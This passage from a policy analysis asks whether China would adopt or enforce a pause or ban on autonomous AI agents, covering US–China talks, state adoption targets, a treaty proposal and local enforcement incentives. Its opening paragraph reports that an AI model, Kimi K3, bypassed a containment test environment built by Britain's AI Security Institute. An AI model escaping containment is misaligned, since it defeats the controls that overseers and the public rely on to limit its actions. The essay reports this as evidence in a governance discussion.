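This confidence may be misplaced. Permissions work only if an agent can't get around them, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it. Limits on credit and computing power are more robust against a commercial agent because a bank or cloud company can enforce them from outside. But officials who believe these controls are enough will see little need for a ban, whether or not they are right.

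### Pauses, treaties and talks

Beijing publicly rejected the one slowdown that Western companies proposed in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and said a worldwide effort would need China's cooperation. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

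Amodei's proposal was easy for Beijing to refuse because he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible and continued to support export controls on chips. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. State media took the same position. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

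A Chinese official could share all of Amodei's fears and still reject such a pause. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in the same Guardian reporting as Su, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. The September exchange is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal to freeze both countries' AI on equal terms, because nobody with the power to make one has done so.

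Some advisers would probably dislike that too. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold back AI because of "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, which would allow rules against a particular dangerous product but probably not a general halt. His opinion does not commit the government.

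*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses only the term "AI". The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither text limits what anyone may build.

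China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, went a little further at the end of September. He said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", in an interview reported in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). "Brakes" is the closest any of these officials came to endorsing a slowdown, but Xie didn't say what would trigger them. He said the November round would deal with the misuse and abuse of AI, which are things people do with it. On 11 November the American treasury secretary said the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

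China says it prefers rules made through the United Nations. Schaefer said in 2024 that some Chinese policymakers wanted an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body would help enforce a treaty, but governments could also create one for AI they intend to keep developing.

### What the state pays for

The government's targets strongly suggest that it does not want to ban agents. Its "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The target rises to more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). The current Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI a main strategy for development.

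In surveys by the Shaqiu think tank, the share of Chinese enterprises using agents rose from 17.3 percent in late 2024 to 40.3 percent by the first half of 2026. These figures can't be compared directly with the government's targets, which also count devices such as smartphones. The government could meet its targets with agents that stop before every payment, so the targets conflict with a ban on agents much more than with limits on autonomy.

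But state media also promote agents that work unsupervised. Xinhua's article of 28 November opens with a factory in Nanjing run by the telecoms company ZTE, where more than 80 agents decide which box goes to which point on the production line. After the factory winds down for the night, one agent studies the next day's orders and has materials moved closer to the lines. ZTE says this has cut the distance travelled to collect materials from over 400 km a month to about 160 km. A rule requiring a person to approve every decision would end this arrangement.

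On 3 November, China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026) described an experimental "super-agent" design from DeepSeek that would monitor information continuously, run several tasks at once and act with less human supervision. DeepSeek reasons that human attention is now the bottleneck, because users have to follow many conversations and keep giving instructions. A state newspaper would be unlikely to present reduced supervision as progress if the leadership were preparing to forbid it, although the article reports a company's plans and isn't a statement of policy.

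Official concern about control can be consistent with funding agents. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that data leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control were holding back large-scale deployment. On that view, safety rules help agents spread, because a factory manager won't install software that might ignore orders.

Current spending doesn't show what Beijing would do after a disaster. Local governments were still using tax breaks to attract Bitcoin miners a couple of years before the crackdown. Su thinks China's central authority over infrastructure and business may make it better able than the United States to respond to an AI disaster, though Wang doubts either government is ready for a real loss of control.

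### A treaty plan in a one-party state

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, shows what could go wrong if Beijing agreed to a ban. Its first phase would halt development of the most powerful models for 20 years. National regulators would license other advanced models, mainly according to the computing power used to train them. The regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

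The plan calls for regulators who are adequately independent of political decisions, which China doesn't have. In 2020 financial regulators halted Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. Regulators who act that quickly on political signals could also ignore a breach if the leadership wanted a laboratory to succeed.

While the leadership supported a ban, a regulator that takes political orders might enforce it faster than an independent one that has to defend each decision in court. But if the leadership changed its mind, nobody inside the system could hold it to the treaty.

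Beijing might have reasons to change its mind. As long as China needs foreign chips, other countries can punish a breach of an AI treaty by cutting off supplies, but that threat weakens as Chinese chipmakers improve. Chinese negotiators would also have to consider whether the United States might leave the treaty, as it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted missile defences.

Companies could cheat without the leadership's knowledge. A laboratory might train several models that each stay below the licensing threshold and combine them later, while its compliance committee signed the forms. Laboratories anywhere could try this, but the risk is greater in China because competition is fierce and internal oversight is weak. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for instance, released apps that exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rivals.

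Foreign inspection may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites in China, where the domestic regulators belong to ministries that the Party runs. A treaty could copy that arrangement for large data centres. The Party's committees inside companies could also pass orders directly to a laboratory's managers. Neither measure would do much about small agents on ordinary computers, but *A Narrow Path* doesn't try to ban those agents.

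### Why local officials might enforce a ban unevenly

City and provincial officials would do much of the daily work of enforcing a ban, and their interests differ from Beijing's. Growth, investment and prestige help their careers. If a local AI company thrives, their governments collect the tax revenue and they get the credit. If its agent causes damage, most of the victims will probably live elsewhere. An official who closes the company therefore gives up local revenue and credit to prevent harm that would probably fall mostly on other parts of the country.

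Air pollution caused a similar conflict between 2013 and 2017. Beijing ordered cuts, but local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. However, smog is much easier to notice than an AI agent that works without approval.

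Local governments now compete for AI companies with grants and cheap rent, as some did for OpenClaw developers in March. An official who has just paid a company to build agents would have to admit a mistake to ban them. Less developed provinces may be the most protective of their AI companies, because they have fewer to lose. Anhui, for example, has the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its technology industry on cloud-computing centres.

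Enforcement could be uneven within a rich city as well as between rich and poor ones. Shanghai has many AI companies, yet its internet office was among the most active in the campaigns against AI misuse. But it mostly removed chatbot characters, and losing those cost the city almost nothing. Under a ban, the same office might delete thousands of small agents and report the total to Beijing, while giving the city's largest AI company a few more months to comply.

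Beijing could reduce the problem by changing how it assesses local governments, as the mining notice did by counting new mines against them in their energy assessments. The CAC, which already makes the final decision on large-model filings, could also take over decisions on agents. It would then have to assess thousands of products itself or rely on information from the local offices whose leniency it was trying to avoid.
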